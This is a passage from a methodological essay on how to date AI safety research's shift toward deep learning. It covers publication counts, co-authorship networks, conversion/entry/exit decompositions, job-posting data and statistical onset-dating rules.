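Labelling may also account for some of the scarcity. Both projects give each safety paper one main subject, so a paper on catching a deceptive model could count as monitoring or red-teaming instead of control. The tracker found 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, while Silva and Oduro found 11. Some of that difference may be real growth, since the tracker includes 2026 even though it covers fewer conferences. But with numbers this small, a slight change in the labelling instructions could have as large an effect.

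Conference papers are a poor way to date a shift towards control or model organisms. They would show it years late or not at all, even if many researchers had already moved to these topics. Forum posts and preprints are likely to show it sooner.

### What AI companies publish

Companies' own lists of publications cover some of the work that conferences miss. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a separate curve for each company to show how its share of safety items had changed.

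The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, but it clearly fell at Anthropic, which has a reputation for focusing on safety. This surprised Finke, who suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams published more. That could easily explain the fall, because safety's share drops whenever the rest of a company's output grows faster.

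Finke thought the measurement was accurate but doubted that it had much to do with what people want to know. The main objection was that a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and OpenAI seemed to publish posts more selectively than Anthropic. The samples were also small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. Finke thought a better version would use preprints and weight them by the number of authors or some other estimate of effort.

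A reader also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis hadn't searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic moved safety posts to that site over time, the move could account for some of the apparent decline.

Another reader argued that public records cannot answer the question, because companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly don't. A change in any of these series could therefore reflect a change in what a company was willing to publish rather than in what its researchers were working on. Google DeepMind also publishes much scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share.

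## Using co-authorship to see who changed topic

An analyst cannot tell from counts of posts, grants and papers whether a field's established researchers switched to deep learning or newcomers arrived already working on it. If only newcomers worked on neural networks, the delay between AlexNet and AI safety's work on them depended on recruitment, so the length of that delay is weak evidence of how quickly anyone changed their mind. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to track individual authors instead of counting documents.

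### Conversion, entry and exit

Suppose a field has 100 authors, 10 of whom work on deep learning. Some years later, 90 of the original authors remain, and 9 of them (10%) work on deep learning. Another 110 authors have joined, and 88 of them (80%) work on it. The share of authors working on deep learning has risen from 10% to 48.5% (97 of 200), but it is still 10% among those who stayed.

Economists have the same problem when average productivity rises, because existing firms may have improved or better ones may have replaced them. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split such a change into three parts. Their formula also works for a share of authors:

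$$p_2 - p_1 = (p_{S2} - p_{S1}) + e\,(p_{E2} - p_{S2}) + x\,(p_{S1} - p_{X1})$$

$p$ is the share of authors working on the topic, 1 and 2 are the earlier and later periods, and $S$, $E$ and $X$ stand for authors who stayed, entered and left. The first term is conversion, the change in $p$ among those who stayed. The second is entry, the gap in $p$ between newcomers and those who stayed, multiplied by the newcomers' share $e$ of all later authors. The third is exit, the gap in $p$ between leavers and those who stayed, multiplied by the leavers' share $x$ of all earlier authors.

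In the example, entry is 0.55 × (80 − 10), or 38.5 percentage points. One of the 10 leavers worked on deep learning, so exit contributes nothing. The table adds a second invented field with the same totals:

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share | 10% → 48.5% | 10% → 48.5% |
| Share among the 90 who stayed | 10% → 10% | 10% → 50% |
| Share among the 110 newcomers | 80% | 47.3% |
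| Conversion | 0 points | +40 points |
| Entry | +38.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Exit | 0 points | 0 points |

An older formula that Melitz and Polanec criticise uses the average of the two overall shares, here 29.25%, as the baseline for every group. It would attribute 8.7 points of the rise to the people who stayed in the first field, only because they had become a smaller part of the field.

Turnover in computer science is high enough that entry matters a great deal. By Li and colleagues' figures, 56% of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025, and two-thirds of those who posted in 2025 had started since 2021. Another 36,574 had posted before 2021 but not during it, so an analyst who compared only 2021 and 2025 would mistake them for newcomers. Comparing periods of several years reduces this error, which could be serious in AI safety if many researchers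 publish only occasionally.

Some newcomers have changed topic too. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, found that 49.5% of first authors on language-model papers in 2023 had never co-authored a paper in arXiv's language category. But 57% of these newcomers had published in another field, and they tended to use language models in that field. Similarly, a deep learning researcher who took up safety in 2016 would count as an entrant to AI safety. Such people are worth separating from those who are new to research.

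In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed established researchers and newcomers separately, though mainly to find out where they published. Among 4,181 established language researchers, the average share of papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. The share of newcomers who published most of their first three papers at those conferences rose from 5% for people who started in 2019 to 21% for those who started in 2024. The study does not measure how many researchers left the field, because it excluded 1,222 established researchers who had stopped publishing on language.

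Whether someone has changed topic also depends on how broad the topics are. Jurgens compared each established author's mix of topics before and after 2020. Authors who had moved away from language conferences had changed topic no more than those who stayed when measured with broad subject labels, but clearly more when measured with 50 narrower groups. About 74% of the papers shared one broad label, "Artificial Intelligence", so a move from decision theory to neural networks could easily be missed.

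Some switching between topics is normal. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that researchers now change topic more often than they used to. A few researchers moving to deep learning are therefore weak evidence of a shift unless the rate is higher than usual. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) measures both how often scientists switch and how far they move. Distance matters because a single move from logic to neural networks is a bigger change than several moves between neighbouring problems in logic.

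### Building a co-authorship network

Co-authorship can show when two communities began to work together. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line, or tie, joins any two people who have written at least one paper together. To date a merger between AI safety theorists and deep learning researchers, an analyst would:

1. Work out which names on the papers belong to the same person.
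2. Assign each author to a group using only papers from before the year in question.
3. Draw a tie between every pair of co-authors on each paper.
4. Count the new ties within and between the groups for each year.

The first tie between the groups gives the earliest possible date. One candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical concerns about AI into a technical research agenda. Paul Christiano was one of its six authors. Whether it counts as a tie depends on how the analyst classifies each author's earlier work. A single joint paper may also lead to no further collaboration, so a more reliable rule would require several new co-author pairs across the groups in each of two successive years.

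The network can also show whether people worked with a deep learning researcher before taking up the subject themselves. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) found that scientists are more likely to start on a new topic when the co-authors already working on it are productive and influential. But people also choose co-authors who share their interests, so an earlier collaboration did not necessarily cause the change.

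Another approach is to find when most authors in a field become connected through chains of co-authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, take this as a sign that a distinct field has formed. In the nine fields they studied, it happened at anywhere from 18 authors (H5N1 influenza) to 6,285 (sustainability science), so no standard number of authors can be used to date a field's formation. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* describes a problem with records that start late. A network that already existed can seem to be forming for the first time as papers accumulate in the data. A collection of AI safety papers that began in 2016 would have this problem.

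The analyst could instead date a merger by a fall in the share of ties that stay within a group. This share has to be compared with the share expected by chance, which depends on the sizes of the groups. If one group has 90% of the authors and the other 10%, and everyone has the same number of ties, random pairing keeps 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of ties within a group. With two equal groups, it keeps 50%. The share could therefore fall steeply just because the smaller group grew.

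Some authors also have far more ties than others. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) allowed for this when it tested whether computer scientists tend to write with people of their own gender. It found no such tendency. Some earlier studies had found one among men, and the paper suggests that the difference may come from controlling for network structure.

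### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller used a co-authorship network to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics. They collected 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by counting its matches to a list of safety keywords and a list of ethics keywords, then combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author as safety, ethics or mixed. They dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 of 20,690.

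They found that 83.1% of ties stayed within a group. To check whether the network's shape alone could explain this, they made 1,000 randomised versions by shuffling the labels among the authors while leaving the ties alone, and another 1,000 by rewiring the ties at random while keeping each author's number of ties. The real rate was significantly higher than in either set (p well below 0.01).

The headline figure probably leaves out many of the people who connect the two subjects, since mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564 authors. Roytburg and Miller report within-group rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These rates imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the groups. Within-group ties are therefore 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%. This matches the headline figure, which would happen only if the calculation ignored ties to mixed authors or assigned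 each mixed author to one group.

The specialists are still clearly separate. If the 1,233 safety specialists and 1,003 ethics specialists were paired at random, only about 51% of ties would fall within a group. But one stray keyword on one paper is enough to label an author "mixed", so it is hard to know how many of those authors really worked on both subjects.

A few people also have a large effect on the result. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most ties, the within-group rate rose to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. A network for a single year would be much smaller, so one well-connected researcher's change of plans could look like two communities merging.

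### From a pooled network to a date

Roytburg and Miller's figure cannot show when a change happened, because they combined all six years. The pooled result would be 83% if the rate had held steady, which would mean no merger, or if it had fallen from 95% of 100 ties in an early year to 80% of 400 ties in a later one, which would mean a substantial merger.

They also labelled authors using papers from the whole period. Someone who wrote only about ethics until 2022 and only about safety afterwards would be labelled "mixed" throughout, so the label wouldn't show when they switched. Dropping authors with only one paper would also remove more newcomers from the last years of a yearly series than from the first, because people who arrived late had less time to write a second.

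Yearly networks would show whether the within-group rate was falling and when the fall began. Each year needs its own chance rate, because Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers during the same six years. The early years would be noisy because they contain few safety papers. Combining two or three years at a time would reduce the noise, but would make the start of the fall harder to date.

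In the years just after AlexNet, AI safety may have had too few researchers to give a useful rate of topic changes. It would be more informative to read the publication list of everyone working in the field in 2012 and note when each person first wrote about neural networks.

### Where the new safety papers come from

Affiliations and acknowledgements give another clue about entry into the field. The conference tracker described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full text of its safety papers for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

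| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text | 9 | 954 |
| With a listed organisation or funder behind them | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) |
| Without one | 4 | 804 |

The established safety organisations and funders supported far more papers in 2026 than in 2019, but most of the growth came from elsewhere. The 2019 percentage is very uncertain because it is based on nine papers, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (about 27% to 81%) is above the 2026 figure. The tracker's makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the drop. The list of safety organisations and funders is a bigger worry, because a paper from a new safety group that nobody had added would count as coming from outside.

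These figures describe institutions, so they don't show which researchers changed topic. The 804 papers could come from machine learning researchers who had taken up safety, from students writing their first papers, or from former employees of safety organisations who had moved to universities. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and a university laboratory with one of its grants counts as part of the safety world even if its members had never worked on safety before. An analyst would have to add each author's earlier publications to find out how many had switched to safety.

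### Names and author lists

A database may mistakenly split one person into two, such as "J. Smith", who wrote about decision theory until 2014, and "Jane Smith", who has written about neural networks since 2015. Her change of topic then looks like one researcher leaving and another arriving. If the database merges two people with the same name, it can show a change of topic that never happened and false ties between groups. Jurgens reduced these errors by matching identifiers from several databases, and used names and co-authors when the match was unambiguous. Pseudonyms on LessWrong make matching harder, because a forum username may have no link to the name on a paper.

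Forum posts also produce few co-authorship ties when people write them alone. As *Evolutionary Dynamics of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2011) points out, someone who never has a co-author stays outside the connected network. A theorist who wrote 50 solo posts would not appear in a count of ties, however influential the posts were. The split into conversion, entry and exit still works for such authors, since it needs only names, dates and topics. Replies between users could stand in for ties, but they are weaker evidence of collaboration because people often reply to disagree.

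Li and colleagues found that the average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. A paper with three authors creates three ties and one with five creates ten, so ties between groups can multiply even if the number of joint projects stays the same. Dividing each tie by the number of pairs on the paper gives every paper equal weight. Matsui's *Return of the solo author* (2026) examines whether generative AI can replace some of the work of human co-authors. If it does, author lists could shrink and ties could become rarer without any two communities drifting apart.

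Honorary authorship, the practice of listing someone who contributed little, can make a professor seem to have taken up safety research when only their student has. The tracker's count for Google DeepMind depends heavily on how papers are credited, since the company appears on 107 safety papers but led only 42. Much of the difference is probably real collaboration or mentoring, but being listed on a paper doesn't show that a researcher has made safety their own topic.

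When Jurgens repeated the main analysis using only papers on which a researcher was the first or last author, the gain for machine learning conferences fell from 8.6 points to 5.6. Counting only first authors is a safer way to identify researchers who changed topic, because the last author is often the head of the laboratory. However, this will miss senior researchers who changed topic but now work mainly through their students. Requiring two or more papers on the new topic instead would include some of them, but would date their change later.

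## Job postings and hiring announcements

Employers advertise jobs before the work starts, so postings for people who can run experiments on neural networks could be one of the earliest public signs that AI safety organisations were turning to deep learning.

A job posting records an intention to hire. It follows a budget decision that outsiders rarely see, and it precedes the hire, any public announcement and the first output. For example, a hypothetical non-profit might approve money for a deep learning team in September 2014, advertise in January 2015, make an offer in April, announce the team in September and publish its first paper in June 2016. The same decision could then be dated to 2014, 2015 or 2016, depending on which record is used.

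The gap between posting and hire also varies. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind advertised in February 2025, planned to reuse the applications for later hires, and did not expect to hold another public hiring round that year. Under that plan, someone hired in November would have been hired nine months after the most recent posting.

Job postings can reveal little about research topics. The same team generally lets its members choose what to work on, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) described its openings as one broad role covering all of its research areas. Existing staff can also change topic without any posting. The team's interpretability researchers used to focus on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. After mostly negative results, they moved most of their effort elsewhere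 (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). Job postings are therefore better evidence of newcomers entering a topic than of established researchers switching to it.

### The 80,000 Hours series

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. But the monthly number rose throughout 2023 and levelled off in 2024, so the higher average in 2024 reflects growth that happened during 2023. For example, if postings climbed steadily from 21 in January 2023 to 105 in December and then stayed at 105, the annual averages would be 63 and 105, even though postings didn't grow during 2024.

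The board's staff also got better at adding jobs, which may explain some of the rise. They regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, but acknowledge that they may miss new ones they haven't heard of. That could delay the first sign of a shift if new organisations take up a topic before established ones do. An analyst could partly correct for better searching by counting only employers that the staff checked throughout the period, though this would leave out new employers altogether.

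The organisation's opinions may also affect the series. Roles needing policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or the board's staff may have looked harder for such jobs.

A 2026 analysis of the board's own data covered 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, or about 100 a month. If both counts used the same definition of an AI role, the board must have listed roughly 120 a month from January 2025, so growth probably resumed after the plateau.

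The board gives each posting one or more skill labels. The research label appeared on 43% of the postings, policy on 24% and software engineering on 21%. The 645 postings from AI companies had a different mix, with 48.7% labelled information security and 37.1% research. These percentages combine three years, so they can't show when demand for any skill changed.

A single employer can also dominate a category. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public institutions. Software engineering appeared on 23.6% of all 386 postings, but on only 11.7% when the Institute's postings are excluded. Repeating the calculation without the largest employer is as useful as removing the most prolific author from a count of forum posts.

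### How a new label imitates a shift

The board introduced a "strategy" label in mid-2024. Until then, its staff had put strategy jobs under "operations". The label appears on 298 (12.2%) of the postings from 1 June 2024 onwards and on two earlier ones. These figures imply roughly 1,200 earlier postings, so the label's share rose from about 0.2%. A program that looks for sudden changes would find one in June 2024, even if employers wanted the same kinds of people as before.

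The new label can also create a false decline in operations. Suppose 20 of the jobs a board lists each month have the operations label, but 12 of them are really strategy jobs. Once the board adds a strategy label, the operations count falls from 20 to eight, and the other 12 jobs are counted as strategy. Counting postings with either label gives 20 in both periods and removes the false decline, as with the EA Forum's "AI risk" and "AI safety" topics.

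The 2026 analysis used the later ratio of strategy to operations jobs to estimate that about 554 of the 702 older postings labelled operations were for operations rather than strategy jobs, but described the estimate as unreliable. The estimate assumes that the ratio was the same before mid-2024, so it can't show whether the ratio changed.

### Changes in which jobs a board lists

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours defended listing jobs at AI companies, even jobs outside safety, because it thought they could be the best career step for some readers. A few months later, a critic on the EA Forum argued that 80,000 Hours should stop listing any jobs at OpenAI. The critic's reasons included OpenAI's failure to give a safety team the computing power it had promised, and agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company.

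The board's manager replied that the board had already dropped OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and listed only the company's information security and direct safety roles. The manager wanted to keep the security roles because they thought even a reckless company should prevent the theft of its models.

The critic and the manager also disagreed about which jobs were really about safety. The critic thought it 60% likely that an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher was mainly for work on making models more capable. The manager went by the team's stated purpose, but would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. An analyst could use that test, but the job series would then depend partly on the paper series it is supposed to be compared with.

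In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The stricter rule probably explains part of the fall at OpenAI. It also affects the 48.7% figure for information security, since security was one of only two kinds of OpenAI job that the 80,000 Hours board accepted for much of the period. By 2026 the board also listed only safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic. The 48.7% therefore describes the jobs the board selected from AI companies, which could be very different from the jobs those companies were trying to fill.

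The job board does not announce every change. For example, its manager, Conor Barnes, removed the funding platform Manifund's listings after reading news about the platform. An analyst who sees an employer disappear from the board should check the employer's own careers page before concluding that it stopped hiring.

The board announced a much larger change in July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because rapid progress in AI had made work on AI seem more urgent. If a board has 60 AI jobs and 40 others, and a rule like this removes 15 of the others, AI's share rises from 60% to 71% with no new AI jobs. The number of AI jobs is therefore a better measure than their share when comparing listings from before and after the change.

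### Open roles at AI companies

An analyst can avoid relying on a job board's selection of listings by using employers' own careers pages. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) did this in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI using data from early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

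Research looks far more prominent on the 80,000 Hours board, where 39.1% of Anthropic's postings were labeled as research. The periods and definitions differ, but the board's preference for safety work probably explains much of the gap.

Denain and Hutcheson don't give research's share for the year before, so their figures can't show whether it fell. Even if the share fell, the number of research jobs could have grown.

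Denain and Hutcheson warn that 20 open roles could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet, and that one advertisement could lead to ten hires or none. They find postings most informative about new projects. For example, OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device, and the descriptions mentioned a camera and a battery. The first machine learning job at an organisation that had previously hired only mathematicians would be much stronger evidence of the turn to deep learning than another such job at an AI company.

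### Stock and flow

A careers page shows the stock of jobs open on a particular day, whereas the number of jobs posted during a month is a flow. A snapshot of the page over-represents jobs that stay open a long time, because they are more likely to be listed on any given day.

The operator of a job board that collects daily from 94 companies measured how long 500 roles stayed open. The median was 46 days, but it differed greatly between kinds of work. Post-training, the further training that a model receives after its initial training, had the shortest. The last two columns below show what would happen if employers posted one role of each kind every day:

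| Kind of role | Median days open | Share of new postings | Approximate share of a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 | 20% | 8% |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 | 20% | 18% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 | 20% | 20% |
| Red-teaming and safeguards | 52 | 20% | 22% |
| Human data and annotation | 74 | 20% | 32% |

The number of roles open at any time is roughly the number posted per day multiplied by the days each stays open. A snapshot of only post-training and alignment roles would contain about 19 post-training roles and 41 alignment roles. Alignment would make up 68% of the openings, even though employers had posted equal numbers of each.

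These percentages are approximate because the exact calculation uses the mean time open, and a few listings that stay open very long can pull the mean well above the median. All 500 roles had closed, so the data leave out jobs that were still open, which probably makes the typical time open look too short.

Comparing snapshots from different years can also mislead if hiring slows down. If employers take twice as long to fill alignment jobs, the number open at any time doubles even if they post no more than before. Slower hiring could have contributed to the rise in sales roles at AI companies, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. For it alone to raise the share of sales roles at Anthropic from 17% to 31%, the time those roles stay open, relative to the company's other jobs, would have had to increase by a factor of about 2.2.

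Monthly counts of open jobs can't be added up to get the number of jobs opened in a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against this in its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, because each count covers only jobs still open on the last business day of the month. A job that stays open for four months could be counted four times.

The number of open positions (stock) can differ greatly from the number of new postings (flow), as it did at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to Jobera (2026), a job tracker, the Center had 16 open positions in mid-May 2026, with an average listing time of 169 days, but had posted nothing new that month. In June, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations, of which 15, more than a fifth, were at the Center.

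AIS Hiring Snapshot collects jobs directly from employers' hiring systems to avoid relying on a curated board's selection, but it misses some employers. Its *Coverage roster* (2026) lists Redwood Research and the governance research organisation GovAI as missing because software could not read their careers pages. If either changed its recruiting software, the change could appear in the data as a sudden burst of hiring.

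### Advertisements without a vacancy, and hires without an advertisement

Some advertisements don't correspond to a vacancy. Voice AI Space's *Research, Post-Training Data* reproduces an advertisement for a researcher on training data, an "evergreen role" that stays open so that people can express interest. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, warned applicants for one job that it would keep the posting up without always reviewing applications. Another of its advertisements remained visible after it had filled the position.

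The official American definition of a job opening would exclude advertisements labelled "evergreen" or "expression of interest". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Establishment and Firm Size Data* (2019) requires a specific position with work available, a possible start within 30 days, and active recruiting outside the employer. An analyst usually can't confirm all three from a web page, but can search for those labels and similar phrases. Evergreen advertisements are still useful for dating a shift if the analyst counts each one once, in the month it first appeared, because that is when the employer made its interest public.

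Duplicate postings can inflate job counts. Google DeepMind's July 2026 announcement had separate United States and United Kingdom application pages for the same broad role. The 2026 analysis of 3,654 postings kept repeat postings for the same job, but its author thought they were unlikely to affect the results much. For a monthly series, an analyst could merge postings with the same employer and nearly identical text, but count them separately if they appear a year apart.

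Employers fill other jobs without advertising them publicly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, suggests that personal connections are the most promising route for people with general rather than research skills. Senior jobs are especially likely to be missing from postings, and 80,000 Hours reports that employers often tell it they want experienced people for roles they may not advertise. An organisation's first deep learning researcher could easily have been someone its staff already knew, in which case its job postings would show the shift to deep learning only from the second or third hire.

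Even a complete set of postings can misstate hiring, because the number of hires per vacancy varies. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, studied a large sample of US employers and found that the rate at which they filled jobs differed by a factor of four between major industries and was much higher at employers that were growing quickly. If AI safety organisations follow the same pattern, postings will understate how much faster the growing ones are hiring.

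### Announcements and headcounts

Hiring announcements often explain what a team plans to do, so they are more useful than standard job descriptions for identifying a change of topic. Google DeepMind's February 2025 announcement described a plan to work much more on monitoring, particularly reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the job titles were just "Research Scientist" and "Research Engineer". Shah and Farquhar later recalled that monitoring experiments had become a priority "a couple of years" before July 2026, so the announcement may have come several months after the decision.

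The Alignment Forum's *Hiring* tag collects many announcements of this kind, though it inherits the problems of other forum tags.

Announcements of new teams have clear dates but can exaggerate change. Google DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016, and its present one grew out of two earlier teams. A count that treated the present team as new would include some existing researchers as new hires.

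Unlike postings, headcounts show how many people work on something. A team of 20 that loses ten people and advertises for ten replacements has many postings but no growth. However, it can be hard to decide whom to count. In 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's safety team said that its size could defensibly be given as anything from 30 to 50 people. The team had nearly doubled, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024. The team member expected the growth rates to be similar wherever the boundary was drawn, which would make growth a better guide than size.

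Comparisons between companies are weaker. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of people working on safety at four AI companies and found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. These figures come from Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat objects that the count lacks a definition of a safety job, which could mean anything from alignment research to moderating what users do.

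Safety's share also depends on hiring in the rest of the company. OpenAI planned to almost double its staff by the end of 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). If it did, safety's share would fall unless the safety teams grew as fast.

Some headcounts aren't independent of other indicators. One estimate of the field's total size based its staff numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic partly on their research agendas and publications. If such a headcount rises along with the number of papers, that is weak evidence that both are right.

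### Careers pages before 2018

The 80,000 Hours figures start in 2023, more than a decade after AlexNet. Archived careers pages could extend the record back to the years when AI safety may have been turning to deep learning. The analyst would start by listing the organisations that worked on AI safety at the time, since a list of today's organisations would leave out those that closed. The analyst would then record the jobs, required skills and date from every saved copy of each organisation's careers page.

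Comparing saved copies of a job posting usually gives a range of dates for a change. If a copy from March 2015 lists only mathematicians and the next copy, from October, lists experience with neural networks, the change happened during those seven months. Reporting October as the date could make the organisation look slower to change than it was.

Archives can miss postings that open and close between saved copies. If an archive saves a page every 90 days, it has about a 46% chance of catching a job that stays open for 41 days and a 21% chance of catching one open for 19 days. Archives may also save the frame of a page without the list of jobs, especially if the list comes from a separate recruiting service. An empty archived page is therefore weak evidence that an employer had no vacancies.

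Hiring announcements on LessWrong could fill some of these gaps. Few organisations worked on AI safety before 2015, so the analyst could read all their advertisements and note when each employer first asked for deep learning skills.

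## Calculating a date and a lag

An analyst with a series of posts, grants, papers or job postings still needs a rule for choosing one date, and sensible rules can give dates years apart on the same data. The conference tracker's counts of AI safety papers are a convenient test because their share rises steeply over only eight years. The counts don't show when AI safety turned to deep learning, but the arithmetic for dating that shift is the same.

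| Year | Safety papers / accepted papers | Exact share | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 / 2,701 | 0.333% | – | 0.18–0.63% |
| 2020 | 26 / 3,669 | 0.709% | +0.38 | 0.48–1.04% |
| 2021 | 31 / 4,674 | 0.663% | −0.05 | 0.47–0.94% |
| 2022 | 48 / 4,998 | 0.960% | +0.30 | 0.73–1.27% |
| 2023 | 101 / 6,619 | 1.526% | +0.57 | 1.26–1.85% |
| 2024 | 370 / 8,905 | 4.155% | +2.63 | 3.76–4.59% |
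| 2025 | 744 / 12,249 | 6.074% | +1.92 | 5.66–6.51% |
| 2026 | 999 / 11,979 | 8.340% | +2.27 | 7.86–8.85% |

### Thresholds, halfway points and fastest growth

A fixed threshold dates a shift to the first year in which the share reaches a chosen level. With a threshold of 1%, the tracker's published shares give 2022, because they round that year's 0.96% up to 1.0%, while the exact shares give 2023. With two more safety papers in 2022, the exact shares would also have given 2022.

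The halfway rule sets the onset date as the first year in which the share reaches half of its final level. Half of the 2026 share is 4.170%. The 2024 share was 4.155%, less than 0.02 percentage points short, so the onset date is 2025. Two more papers would have moved it to 2024.

The halfway rule also depends on when the data end. An analyst whose data ended in 2025 would have used a threshold of only 3.04% and dated the same shift to 2024. If safety's share reaches 16% in a few years, the onset date will move to 2026. The rule works well for a series that has levelled off, but safety's share has not levelled off.

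The fastest-growth rule picks the year with the largest rise. The share rose most in 2024, both in percentage points and as a ratio (2.7 times the 2023 share). The number of safety papers rose most in 2025, by 374, compared with a rise of 269 in 2024. An analyst who uses this rule has to state which kind of growth it refers to.

A threshold can also be set relative to an earlier level. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five AI conferences by topic. They counted a topic as having "exploded" if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. The tracker's safety papers first meet this threshold in 2024.

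Khanbayov and Kurban's result depends on how fast the field was growing, even though they chose a relative threshold to avoid this. The conferences they studied published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic with a constant share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, so a topic's share had to rise by only about a third for it to count as exploding.

They also tried to identify these topics in advance, which is much harder than dating a shift afterwards. Using data up to 2022, they flagged topics that were new, growing fast, present at several conferences and not yet large. Only 19 of the 71 topics they flagged went on to triple. They missed another 11 that did, including interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as new. Their rule did about twice as well as picking topics at random.

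Some topics have no natural onset date. Khanbayov and Kurban found that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, grew every year, from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. A threshold would still give an onset date, but a slight change in the threshold would change that date. The choice of threshold matters less for language models, which went from under 340 papers a year to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

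### How far to trust small counts

Nine papers in 2019 could easily have been six or 13 if a few authors had chosen other projects or a few reviewers had been stricter. The last column of the table allows for this kind of chance. It treats each year's papers as draws from an underlying rate and uses the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

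Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of accepted papers, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, centers the interval on the observed share. This works badly for small counts, because the true share can't be below zero and so can be further above the observed share than below it.

The intervals for 2020 and 2022 both include 1%, so the threshold rule can't reliably distinguish between the years before 2023. The 2023 interval lies entirely above 1%.

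The analyst can estimate the resulting uncertainty in the date by simulating the series many times. Each simulation draws a new number of safety papers for every year, using that year's observed share as the probability, and then applies the rule. With the 1% threshold, about 58% of simulations would give 2023, about 39% 2022, and the rest an earlier year. With the halfway rule, 2024 and 2025 would each come up about half the time. The fastest-growth rule is steadier because the rise in 2024 was clearly larger than the rise in 2023, but it would occasionally give 2026.

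These calculations account for chance variation, but may understate it because one research group can submit several related papers. They don't account for mistakes in sorting the papers. If the tracker's language model had wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the 2022 papers, about five of that year's 48 safety papers would not be about safety, and the threshold result depends on just two papers.

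### Fitting a change point

The simple rules use one or two years of data at a time, while a change-point method uses the whole series. It divides the years into segments, treating the level as constant within each, and selects the division that best fits the data.

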